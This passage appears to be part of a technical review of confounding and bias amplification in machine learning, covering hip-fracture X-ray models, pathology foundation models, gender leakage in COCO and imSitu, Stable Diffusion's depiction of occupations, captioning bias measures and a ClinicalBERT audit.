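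A balanced test set can show whether a trained model depends on a confounder, without retraining. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. The model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. But a model given no images, only facts such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, scored 0.89.

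For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, the researchers chose an image without one from a patient who was as similar as possible. They did this several times, matching on more variables each time.

| Variables matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random images without a fracture) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also hospital variables such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

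When all the variables were matched, the model performed no better than chance. It had apparently predicted fractures from patient characteristics and the circumstances of the scan, and had learned almost nothing about broken bones. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

The model was weak. Its training data included only 572 images with fractures, all reduced to 299 by 299 pixels, and it summarised each image in ten numbers. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. The stronger model had about twice as many training images, a 12% fracture rate in its data, and a first step that zoomed in on the hip joint. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less strict, but the result suggests that a model with good enough evidence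 need not rely on confounders.

A model can reasonably use patient information to predict hip fractures, since older people break their hips more often. Badgeley and colleagues argue that this can help a system that works alone. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's age and symptoms counts the same facts twice if they treat the model's score as separate evidence. In a simulation, combining the score with patient data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

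Matching can only cover recorded variables, and testing at a new hospital can miss confounding that is also present there. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube as treatment. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Medical imaging in 2025 and 2026

Recent work examines foundation models, large networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. A confounder in those numbers can affect every system built on them. In pathology, where the images show tissue under a microscope, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as sources of differences between medical centres.

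*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models and found that images from the same centre significantly influenced errors in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that for nine of the ten, a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. A later benchmark, PathoROB, covered 20 models and 34 centres. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), several of these models grouped images more by centre than by biology, and errors increased as the researchers strengthened the link between centre and label.

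*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) examined how centre effects carry through to predictions for whole slides. As the correlation between centre and label in the data rose, accuracy fell for most combinations of model and dataset. Two models trained on both images and text, CONCH and KEEP, performed well on breast cancer slides even when the correlation was strong. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that a measure of centre effects in the models' numerical representations correlated closely with how much later predictions relied on shortcuts.

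A model's features can contain information about the centre that the model doesn't use. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) calls a confounder's presence in the features a prerequisite for relying on it, not evidence of reliance. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a classifier could identify the site of brain scans from a network that had not yet been pretrained. A direct test has to change the suspected cue while keeping the medical content the same, and check whether the prediction changes.

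Removing every trace of the centre may also discard real differences between patients. In the brain-scan study, for example, "site" covers the people each centre recruited as well as its equipment. However, developers can reduce centre effects without much apparent loss. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training made every model tested more robust to differences between centres, with only small changes in how well its features separated the biological classes.

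Even a single device can introduce confounding. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of scanners that combine light and sound, warns that sensors wear out and software changes over time. If researchers scan patients first and healthy volunteers months later, a model could learn to recognise the age of the sensor instead of the disease.

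## What balanced datasets reveal

Bias amplification does not seem to come only from labels occurring more often with one gender, so equalising the counts may not end it. Wang and colleagues discarded photographs from COCO and imSitu until each label occurred nearly equally often with women and men. This left almost no association between gender and the recorded labels for a model to exaggerate, but by their measure, models trained on the remaining photographs amplified bias about as much as before.

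The result suggests that models pick up gender from unlabelled features. But the smaller datasets also made the models less accurate, and the measure compares two different kinds of data. *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) reports almost no amplification when a version of the same measure is applied to balanced subsets of COCO and imSitu.

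### Guessing gender from labels

Count-based scores are no use here, because they are zero on balanced data. Wang and colleagues instead measured how much the labels reveal about gender. They trained a second model, called an attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from its labels alone, without seeing the picture. Dataset leakage is the share of new photographs for which the attacker guesses correctly:

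dataset leakage = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ f(Y_i) = g_i ]

Here *f* is the attacker, Y_i is the set of true labels for photograph *i*, and g_i is the person's gender. The bracket equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The attackers' training and test sets had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score 50%. Model leakage is the same quantity for an attacker whose input is the first model's predictions instead of the true labels.

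On the full COCO dataset, an attacker guessed gender correctly from the true labels 67.7% of the time and from a model's predictions 70.5% of the time. The difference of 2.7 points understates the amplification, because the model makes mistakes, and random mistakes destroy information about gender. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the predictions. They judged accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. The corrupted labels gave away gender only 60.5% of the time, so

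amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same F1

= 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points

A positive score means the predictions reveal more about gender than true labels with the same amount of random error added. The score doesn't depend on an initial direction of bias, and the model under test doesn't have to predict gender.

A better attacker might detect more leakage, so each leakage figure is a minimum. Wang and colleagues tried attackers with one to four layers on the COCO predictions, using between a quarter and all of the training data, and model leakage stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%. But amplification is calculated as the difference between two minimums, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

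### Balancing by discarding photographs

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, to predict the objects in COCO and the activities in imSitu. They limited how much more often a label could appear with one gender than with the other, trying ratios of 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 1.

Each photograph in imSitu shows one activity, so the researchers could balance the dataset by discarding surplus photographs of the more common gender. COCO photographs often show several objects, so removing one to balance the genders for handbags can unbalance them for benches. The researchers went through the objects repeatedly until all of them met the limit on the gender ratio. The closest they could get to equality was a ratio of 1.08.

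| Dataset and limit | Training images | F1 | Leakage, true labels | Leakage, true labels with random errors | Leakage, predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no limit | 22,826 | 53.8 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, 3 to 1 | 17,474 | 52.6 | 62.0% | 57.5% | 67.8% | 10.3 |
| COCO, 2 to 1 | 15,473 | 52.0 | 56.8% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 9.7 |
| COCO, 1 to 1 | 6,156 | 42.9 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
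| imSitu, no limit | 24,301 | 40.1 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, 3 to 1 | 21,143 | 37.6 | 68.1% | 56.0% | 75.8% | 19.8 |
| imSitu, 2 to 1 | 19,149 | 36.4 | 68.2% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 19.7 |
| imSitu, 1 to 1 | 14,684 | 33.9 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

With equal counts, the true labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the predictions still revealed a good deal. Amplification barely changed in either dataset. It was somewhat higher, at 12.9 points for COCO and 21.9 for imSitu, with the 2017 type of model, which predicts gender together with the labels.

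Balancing reduced leakage from the predictions by seven points on COCO. Amplification stayed the same because leakage from the corrupted labels fell by about as much. On imSitu, leakage from the predictions fell by only two points.

An attacker could guess gender correctly from imSitu's true labels as often when the gender ratio for each activity was limited to 2 to 1 as when there was no limit. This is probably because Wang and colleagues took their test images from the original dataset. The attacker only has to learn which gender is more common for each activity, and a 2 to 1 majority is enough to learn that. If the test images had also met the limit, no attacker could have been correct more than about 66% of the time.

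### Gender cues throughout the picture

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining amplification to features they couldn't balance because nobody had labelled them, such as the children in cooking scenes. COCO has labels for only 80 types of object, and anything else can differ between its photographs of women and its photographs of men.

They also trained networks on the unbalanced photographs with parts of the people hidden. In COCO, blacking out faces reduced amplification only slightly, from 9.9 points to 9.3, and blacking out the whole person still left 6.0 points, more than half of the original amount. In imSitu, covering a rectangle around the person cut amplification from 20.5 points to 10.1, but the network's F1 also fell, from 40.1 to 22.8.

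In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) investigated how widespread such cues are. They trained models to predict gender from altered COCO photographs and measured the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
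| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The positions of the person's joints | 64.8% |
| A rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4% |
| The photograph reduced to 7 by 7 pixels | 59.2% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Even the average colour of a photograph carries some information about the gender of the person in it. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Women took up 18% of the image area on average and men 13%. More men were shown in action, and more women were shown standing still.

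The results were similar when the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women. They also found such cues in OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. A network trained on COCO images in which rectangles covered the people had an AUC of 60.7% on OpenImages, so some of the same cues appear in both datasets.

No one could balance a dataset for every colour, pose and background. Many of these features are also useful for the model's task, since a sports field is good evidence that an image contains a ball. When Meister and colleagues applied an adversarial method that hides gender cues, 77% of the pixels it removed were outside the person.

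Meister and colleagues caution that the presence of a cue doesn't mean that a model trained for another task will use it. An AUC of 58% is also weak evidence about any one photograph. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) propose a test of whether a model relies on such cues. It ranks the regions of an image by their importance to each of three models: the model under test, a model that predicts the attribute, and a baseline trained on balanced data. If the model under test relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's more than the baseline's does. But if models trained on balanced data also use unlabelled cues, as Wang and colleagues believe, comparison with this baseline could understate the tested model's reliance on them.

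### The effect of having fewer photographs

Balancing COCO removed 73% of the training images, and the model's F1 fell by 11 points. The experiment had no unbalanced training set of the same size for comparison, so balancing could have reduced amplification while the loss of data increased it, with the two effects cancelling out. Hall and colleagues found that changing the amount of training data can increase or decrease amplification.

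Results under the milder limits partly address this objection. At a limit of 2 to 1, COCO kept two thirds of its images, and the F1 score fell by less than two points. Leakage from the true labels fell from 67.7% to 56.8%, but amplification barely changed.

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) provide a better comparison in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, using 28,487 COCO training images and 51 objects. They balanced the data by discarding images and, separately, by duplicating them, which keeps every original photograph. To test the role of unlabelled features more directly, they also used an image generator to replace the people in each photograph. Every scene then appeared once with a synthetic woman and once with a synthetic man, so the background could no longer indicate gender.

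The generator might have introduced its own gender cues, such as brighter clothes for women. The researchers therefore made 30 versions of each image per gender and selected the one that best matched the prompt while preserving the original objects and colours. They tested the trained networks on real photographs.

| Training data | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
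| Balanced by discarding images | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Balanced by duplicating images | 9.7 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| Same backgrounds for both genders | 7.5 | 8.4 | 8.2 |

The figures measure how much more the predictions revealed about gender than the true labels did. They aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' figures, because Hirota and colleagues weighted each correct guess by the attacker's confidence and did not add random errors to the true labels.

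Duplicating images reduced leakage by about a quarter in all three networks, while discarding them had little or no effect in two. The loss of data therefore probably hid some of the benefit of balancing in Wang and colleagues' 2019 experiment. Equalising the backgrounds reduced leakage by 41% to 55%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This strongly supports the explanation by unlabelled features, although the synthetic dataset also had more images than the original. Some leakage remained, perhaps because the synthetic people still differed in ways that the filters missed.

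### Scores compared with labels

A more serious weakness in the 2019 experiment is that the two attackers received different kinds of data. The dataset attacker received only whether each label applied, while the model attacker received a continuous score for every label, which contains much more information.

In an invented example, half of the women and half of the men in a dataset are cooking, and a model gives these scores:

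| | Cooking | Not cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Men | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of one half, every hard prediction is correct. An attacker that sees only those predictions can only guess each person's gender, so model leakage is 50%, while one that sees the scores can identify everyone's gender, so leakage is 100%. The model is the same in both cases, and its average score doesn't differ between women and men. High leakage from scores therefore doesn't show that a model gives one gender a label too often.

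In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) measured amplification using predicted labels instead of scores, on 20,792 imSitu images showing 200 activities. They found amplification of 8.7 points for a network trained on features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Wang and colleagues had measured 20.5 points on imSitu. Using labels instead of scores may explain part of the difference, but the networks and images also differed, and neither figure comes from balanced data.

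Tong and colleagues also tested CLIP without training it on imSitu and measured 7.1 points. This model can't have amplified a bias learned from imSitu, so its score reflects associations from other training data or mistakes that depend on what the pictures show.

Random errors do not represent a model's mistakes well. A model is more likely to confuse frying with cooking than with repairing a car. If women appear more often in both frying and cooking images, confusing the two preserves information about gender, whereas a random error usually destroys it. A correction based on random errors can therefore make a model appear to amplify bias when it only confuses similar activities.

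The correction matters much more for the unbalanced data than for the balanced. Without it, amplification would rise from 2.7 points on the full COCO dataset to 10.1 on the balanced version, and from 8.7 to 20.8 points for imSitu. The finding that balancing leaves amplification unchanged therefore depends on the correction. The finding that predictions leak gender after balancing doesn't, because balanced labels contain little information about gender for random errors to remove.

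### A directional score for balanced data

Leakage also can't show whether gender influences the predicted label or the label influences the predicted gender. Tokas and colleagues proposed a score called directional predictability amplification, or DPA, which separates the two. To find out how gender affects the labels, they train one attacker to predict the true labels from gender and another to predict the model's labels from gender. The score is

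DPA = (Ψ_model − Ψ_data) / (Ψ_model + Ψ_data)

where each Ψ measures how well that attacker predicts. For the opposite direction, both attackers receive the true labels, and they predict either people's true gender or the gender that the model assigned. As in the original method, the researchers first add random errors to the true data to match the model's accuracy.

Dividing by the sum keeps the score between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to changes from a low starting point. If an attacker's accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, DPA is 0.05 / 1.15 = 0.043. If it rises from 90% to 95%, DPA is 0.05 / 1.85 = 0.027. Leakage amplification is five points in both cases.

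Tokas and colleagues tested DPA on the balanced COCO images by gradually hiding the people, as they had with the unbalanced images. In a vision transformer, the label-to-attribute DPA rose from 0.023 with people visible to 0.104 with a box covering each person. In VGG16, an older network, it rose from 0.002 to 0.010. In a separate analysis, the estimated share of VGG16's evidence for gender that came from outside the person rose from 63% to 81%. The count-based directional score stayed at zero throughout.

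They also ranked nine networks on imSitu by how sensitive each one's gender predictions were to the activity, then checked which bias scores gave the same order. On the unbalanced images, DPA misplaced only the three least sensitive networks, for a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation for leakage amplification was about zero, but leakage isn't meant to measure this direction, so the comparison favours DPA. The DPA scores were all within 0.0003 of zero, so their order could depend on very small differences. On the balanced images, DPA again misplaced only the three least sensitive networks, two of which were the same as before.

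### One planted pixel

In another experiment, Tokas and colleagues added their own unlabelled cue to a set of COCO images, with 288 images for each combination of gender and label ("sink" or "not sink"). The cue was a pixel whose fixed colour and position identified the class, and only some images in each class had it. They added it to more images of men than of women in the "sink" class, and to more images of women in the "not sink" class.

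The attribute-to-label DPA rose from 0.083 to 0.138 as the difference in how often women and men had the pixel grew from 5 to 20 percentage points. The count-based directional score and leakage amplification were zero at every setting. According to the article, only DPA detected the growing bias, but the multi-label score from *Men Also Do Laundry* also rose steadily, from 0.257 to 0.302.

The network had little evidence to use besides the planted pixels. It was right only about 55% of the time on test images without them, compared with 71% to 75% on images with them. The experiment shows that a network can learn a bias from a hidden cue in balanced data, but a network that recognised sinks well might have relied on the pixels much less.

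### When DPA measures something else

DPA can be positive even if a model treats women and men identically. Suppose half of the women and half of the men in a dataset are cooking, and a model labels 80% of each group "cooking". There is no gap between women and men in the data or in the predictions. But an attacker who always answers "cooking" predicts the model's labels with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for the true labels. Measured by accuracy, DPA is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23.

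This also affects the results for the balanced COMPAS sample, where Tokas and colleagues obtained an attribute-to-label DPA of 0.100. The decision tree predicted a new arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones, but it also predicted new arrests for only 40% of defendants overall, instead of 50%. An attacker that ignored race and always answered "no new arrest" would therefore be right 60% of the time. Knowing each person's race wouldn't improve its accuracy, because "no new arrest" was the more common prediction for both groups. If the improvement were measured by cross-entropy, which takes the attacker's confidence into account, race would explain only about a quarter of it.

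Tokas and colleagues give a related example in which a company hires 25 of 100 men and 25 of 50 women. The outcome is unbiased under DPA because the numbers hired are equal, but biased under the count-based directional score because the hiring rates differ. They recommend the count-based score for such cases.

### Why two studies of leakage disagree

Tokas and colleagues measured leakage amplification of 0.001 to 0.007 for VGG16 on the balanced COCO images. For all nine networks on balanced imSitu, it was within 0.0001 of zero. Wang and colleagues had earlier measured leakage amplification of 10.4 and 21.6 percentage points.

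The difference in units between the two studies doesn't explain the gap. Tokas and colleagues scored attackers by 1 divided by cross-entropy, which is the average penalty for the probabilities an attacker assigns. An attacker that is right 63% of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 63% has a cross-entropy of about 0.66. At 53%, the cross-entropy is about 0.69. The difference between the reciprocals of these values is about 0.07, which would be the COCO result of Wang and colleagues on this scale. That is at least ten times the figures Tokas and colleagues obtained. The imSitu result of Wang and colleagues would be about 0.3.

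The choice of labels could explain part of the gap for COCO. Both studies used 6,156 balanced images, but Tokas and colleagues kept only 12 object labels, and fewer labels give an attacker less information about gender. When Meister and colleagues predicted gender from the true labels, the AUC was 75.4% with all 80 objects and 58.0% with ten random ones.

For imSitu, neither balancing nor the choice of labels can be the main reason the results differ, because Tokas and colleagues also found leakage amplification below 0.003 on their unbalanced images. Those images had the same numbers of men and women as the full dataset of Wang and colleagues, although Tokas and colleagues say they left out the most skewed activities. When Wang and colleagues limited the skew to a similar ratio of 3 to 1, they still measured leakage amplification of 19.8 points.

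That leaves the method, including the networks, what the attackers saw and how the researchers scored the attackers. Tokas and colleagues illustrate the correction for accuracy with an example of flipping 30% of labels to match predictions that are 70% accurate, which suggests that their attackers saw hard predictions rather than continuous scores. The results of Tong and colleagues suggest that hard predictions could explain much of the gap on imSitu, but not a score of zero.

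Cross-entropy can also hide leakage because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. An attacker that is right 63% of the time but always assigns 95% probability to its answer has a cross-entropy of 1.14, worse than the 0.69 for a coin flip. In *TEMPER* (2026), a study of gender and ethnicity in face recognition data, the attackers overfitted the people in the training set and became too confident about new ones. Leakage measured by cross-entropy was then negative, which the study treats as uninformative about the attribute.

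The planted pixel gives another reason to doubt the near-zero results. If gender helps predict the model's label, the label must also help predict gender. Yet leakage amplification was zero at every setting, while DPA was clearly positive. Either the leakage attackers failed to detect a real association, or DPA reflected a general excess of one label.

The method therefore explains most of the disagreement on imSitu, but the published results don't show which part of the method is responsible. For COCO, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of using fewer objects. Running both kinds of attacker on the same predictions, with scores and then with hard labels, would settle the question.

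### Combinations of labels

Some hidden associations in a balanced dataset involve combinations of recorded labels. Suppose 50 men appear with both a laptop and a tie, 50 men with neither, 50 women with only a laptop and 50 women with only a tie. Each object appears with 50 men and 50 women, so the dataset is balanced. But everyone with both objects is a man, and a model can learn this association.

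In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Dora Zhao and colleagues found that photographs of unloading and photographs taken indoors in the imSitu dataset both show more men than women, but photographs of people unloading things indoors show more women. The women are often unloading laundry or dishes, while the men are typically unloading packages outdoors.

Their measure applies the count-based scores to every combination of labels that occurs with a group in both the training and test sets. They tested it on handwritten digits, assigning half of the digits to each of two groups. They then coloured three corner pixels white in patterns that were balanced for each pixel but not for combinations of pixels.

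| White pixels | Group's share in the training data | Group's share in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Top left and bottom left | 80% | 92% |
| Top left and top right | 49% | 50% |
| Bottom left and top right | 80% | 99% |
| All three | 94% | 100% |

The scores for single labels were all zero, although the network had strengthened three of the four associations.

The evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. Dora Zhao and colleagues duplicated images in COCO and imSitu until women and men were nearly balanced for each label. They then averaged the size of the change in each association, ignoring whether it had grown or shrunk. For the original score, the average change in COCO was 5.5 percentage points for single labels and 21.9 when they included combinations. In imSitu, the corresponding figures were 1.3 and 9.4 points.

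These larger figures ignore whether each change was positive or negative, so they do not mean that the models amplified the bias in most combinations. When the researchers kept the signs, the averages including combinations were −16.3 points for COCO and −2.4 for imSitu, so the associations became weaker overall.

Rare combinations probably explain part of both results. If a combination appears in only one training image, and that image shows a man, men's share is 100% and can only stay the same or fall. If the model predicts the combination only once in the test set, the share can only be 0% or 100%. Random variation can therefore produce large changes in this share even if the model has learned nothing about the combination. The controlled experiment with digits is therefore better evidence that models exploit combinations.

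Balancing single labels also leaves most of these changes in place. Duplicating images reduced the average size of the changes only from 14.5 to 14.0 points in COCO and from 37.5 to 35.8 in imSitu. Balancing every combination is impractical because the 52 objects in this version of COCO form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 groups of three, many of which appear in few photographs or none.

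## Amplification in models that generate images and text

Researchers can test a classifier by comparing its prediction for a photograph with the photograph's true label. A generated picture or sentence has no true label, so they have to choose which training examples to compare it with. A poor choice can make a model that only reproduces a bias appear to amplify it.

### Stable Diffusion and its captions

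Seshadri and colleagues studied how Stable Diffusion depicts 62 occupations, including CEOs, dietitians and the engineers mentioned earlier. They wrote four prompts for each occupation and generated 500 images per prompt, or 124,000 in all. For comparison, they used images from LAION, the public collection of web images and captions on which Stable Diffusion was trained. For each occupation, they randomly selected 500 LAION images whose captions mentioned it. They then used CLIP to classify each person's gender, and in both sets kept only images with a single face and a clear result.

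As with the engineers, amplification is how much further the gender split is from even in the output than in the data. The researchers averaged it over the occupations, leaving out any whose majority gender differed between the data and the output, so a shift from 55% women to 20% would not have counted.

The average was 12.57 percentage points. They then kept the generated images and changed only the training images used for comparison.

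| Captions of the training images | "Photo of the face of" | "Portrait photo of" | "Smiling" | "At work" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Those that don't give a gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
| Both conditions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

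Choosing captions similar to the prompt also helps to match the meaning of the occupation. A random caption containing "president" might refer to the head of a local business association, while Stable Diffusion mostly produced images of heads of state. The captions closest to the prompt were also mainly about heads of state.

In a final test, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure is low partly because about 60% of the captions specified the person's gender, and the generated images matched it 98% of the time. For captions that didn't specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of how much the model adds when the prompt leaves gender open.

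### Why captions name the rarer gender

People often mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Captions identified someone as a woman less often in occupations with a larger share of women (a correlation of −0.46).

An invented dataset of 500 mechanics, a fifth of them women, shows what these two rates do to the comparison.

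| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption gives the gender | 68 | 120 | 36% |
| Caption doesn't give the gender | 32 | 280 | 10% |
| All captions | 100 | 400 | 20% |

A model that matched these data perfectly would show women in 10% of its pictures when the prompt didn't specify a gender. It would appear to amplify the bias by about 10 percentage points when compared with all the captions, but would show no amplification when compared only with captions that resemble the prompt.

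The gender words confound the comparison, as severity of illness did in the drug example. They affect who appears in the picture, and they are common in captions (188 of the 500 in the example) but absent from the prompts. Seshadri and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups, often because the subgroups make up different shares of the totals being compared.

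With both conditions applied, the unexplained amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the other two. Small changes in wording had large effects. The prompt "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Captions can also imply a gender without stating it, for example by mentioning a beard.

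Another possible source is CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. CLIP's training data are not public, so any bias the encoder adds would look like amplification relative to LAION. The sampler can also contribute, as Roos and colleagues found by changing only its settings.

### What people see when they write short prompts

Whatever the reason, the prompt "a photo of an engineer" is still less likely to produce a woman than the training images would suggest. A website that replaced such photographs with generated ones would therefore show fewer female engineers. The average of 12.57 points reasonably estimates this effect for the prompts in the study, but it doesn't reliably measure how far the model departs from what it learned.

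The study did not collect users' prompts, which may be longer or specify a gender. Seshadri and colleagues say that people are unlikely to write prompts that match training captions exactly, so the figure of 0.68 doesn't reflect ordinary use either.

If the skew comes from captions that mention gender mainly when it is unusual, developers could reduce it by rewriting the captions to resemble the prompts people use. In the example of the mechanics, a model trained without the gender words would learn that 20% of mechanics are women, not 10%. But it would also lose examples from which to learn what those words mean, so developers might prefer to train on both versions of the captions.

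### How much bias co-occurrence predicts

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined far more words than earlier work, which covered occupations. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million images with captions. An object detector found 277 million people in it, of whom 200 million were large enough in the picture to classify. Three models that process both images and text labelled a sample, and the researchers trained a classifier on the cases where the three labels agreed, then used it to label the rest. On 648 images that people also labelled, the classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes assigned a gender where people answered "unclear".

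About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Men appeared with crime-related words in the captions 57% more often than expected from their share of the images. People the classifier labeled as Middle Eastern appeared with these words 206% more often than expected.

To study gender bias, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated women's share of the images that had the word in the caption and showed only women or only men. They compared this share with two kinds of model:

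- For CLIP, they measured how much more closely the word matched images of women than images of men.
- For Stable Diffusion, they generated images of "a picture of a" person in each role and calculated women's share.

A straight line fitted to the shares in the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which images of women and men the researchers used, and for 63% and 64% in two versions of Stable Diffusion. They summarise this by saying that 60% to 70% of gender bias can be predicted from co-occurrence.

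These percentages do not measure amplification. Suppose a model doubled every departure from an even split:

share in output = 50 + 2 × (share in data − 50)

If a model doubled every bias, a word with 60% women in the data would have 70% in the output, and one with 70% would have 90%. A straight line relating the two would still account for all of the variation. The 30% to 40% of variation that Girrbach and colleagues could not explain with a straight line need not be amplification. They suggest that some of it comes from indirect links, where a word picks up a gender association from words that often appear beside it. Fitting curves instead raised the explained share by only one to three percentage points.

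The data and the output were not directly comparable either. CLIP's bias is a difference in similarity, which is not on the same scale as a percentage of women. Stable Diffusion's output is measured as a percentage, but the training captions could mention gender while the prompts did not, and the model trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B. Researchers could use the new labels to repeat the comparison for all these words without the captions that mention gender.

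### Captions that models write

Captioning models describe a given picture in a sentence. Researchers can compare their captions with human captions of the same pictures, so any mismatch can't come from differences between the pictures. It can still come from differences in how people and models write.

LIC, a measure that Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia proposed in 2022, applies the idea of leakage to captions. It removes words such as "man" and "she", then trains one classifier to guess the person's gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's. The score is positive if the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human ones.

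People use a wider vocabulary than captioning models, so LIC replaces any human word that the model never uses with a blank. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, point out that this can erase evidence of bias. If a model never uses "tire" or "diaper", human captions about a person changing a tire and a person changing a diaper become identical. They instead replaced each missing word with the closest one in the model's vocabulary, such as "wheel" for "tire". The average LIC score for the human captions rose from 0.669 to 0.697 or 0.711, depending on how they measured closeness. Amplification is the model's score minus the human score, so the higher human score lowers it by about 0.03 or 0.04.

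Nair and colleagues also proposed a directional measure, DBAC. In a controlled test, they selected human-written captions in which each object appeared equally often with men and women, but the verbs differed. For example, captions about men in bed used "lay" more often, and those about women used "sit". Measures based only on gender and object words detected no bias. DBAC's bias estimate rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the researchers made the verbs more unequal.

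They then hid the people in COCO photographs in stages, as Wang and Russakovsky had done for classifiers, and used a model called BLIP to caption the images. The label-to-attribute score for gender rose from 0.10 with the people visible to 0.33 with a box over each person, while LIC fell from 0.11 to almost zero.

Eight of 13 captioning models had positive label-to-attribute scores, the highest being 0.27. Three of the 13 had never trained on COCO's captions, so their scores can't show amplification of a bias in those captions. All three scores were negative, so eight of the ten models that did train on COCO had positive scores. This fits the earlier results for COCO classifiers, which amplified bias mainly when they predicted gender from the scene.

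The attribute-to-label scores were negative for all 13 models, from −0.09 to −0.76. Nair and colleagues conclude that every model became fairer in naming objects, but their formula allows another explanation. For each set of captions, it multiplies the attacker's accuracy by the frequency of the object word:

bias = accuracy × P(object) / P(gender)

DBAC is the difference between the model's bias and the human bias, divided by their sum. Suppose a model mentions guitars half as often as people do, for men and women alike, and the attackers are equally accurate. The score is then (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1) = −0.33, although the link between guitars and gender is the same for the model as for people. Negative scores could therefore arise partly because models name fewer objects than people do.

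### A clinical language model

An unequal comparison can also make a model seem to contradict its data. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) examined a language model trained on notes from one American medical center. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted a description such as "Black female", and hid a word such as "refused". Soetan then tested whether the model gave the hidden word a different probability than when the same sentence described a white man.

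Soetan found 32 statistically significant differences and compared the direction of each with how often the word appeared in notes about patients of that race. The directions were opposite in 21 cases (66%), including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan counts these cases as bias amplification and concludes that most of the bias comes from the model, not the data.

Amplification normally means a stronger association in the same direction, so these cases are reversals. "Refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, but the model made the word less likely for Black women than for white men. The audit's definition would have classified a model that exaggerated the pattern in the notes as reflecting it rather than amplifying it.

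The comparison has the same weakness as the one between prompts and captions. The word counts cover all notes about patients of a given race, including sentences that don't mention race, while every test sentence mentions it. Soetan acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be rare in the notes and that the counts ignore context. A closer comparison would use only sentences in which a doctor wrote the patient's race and gender.

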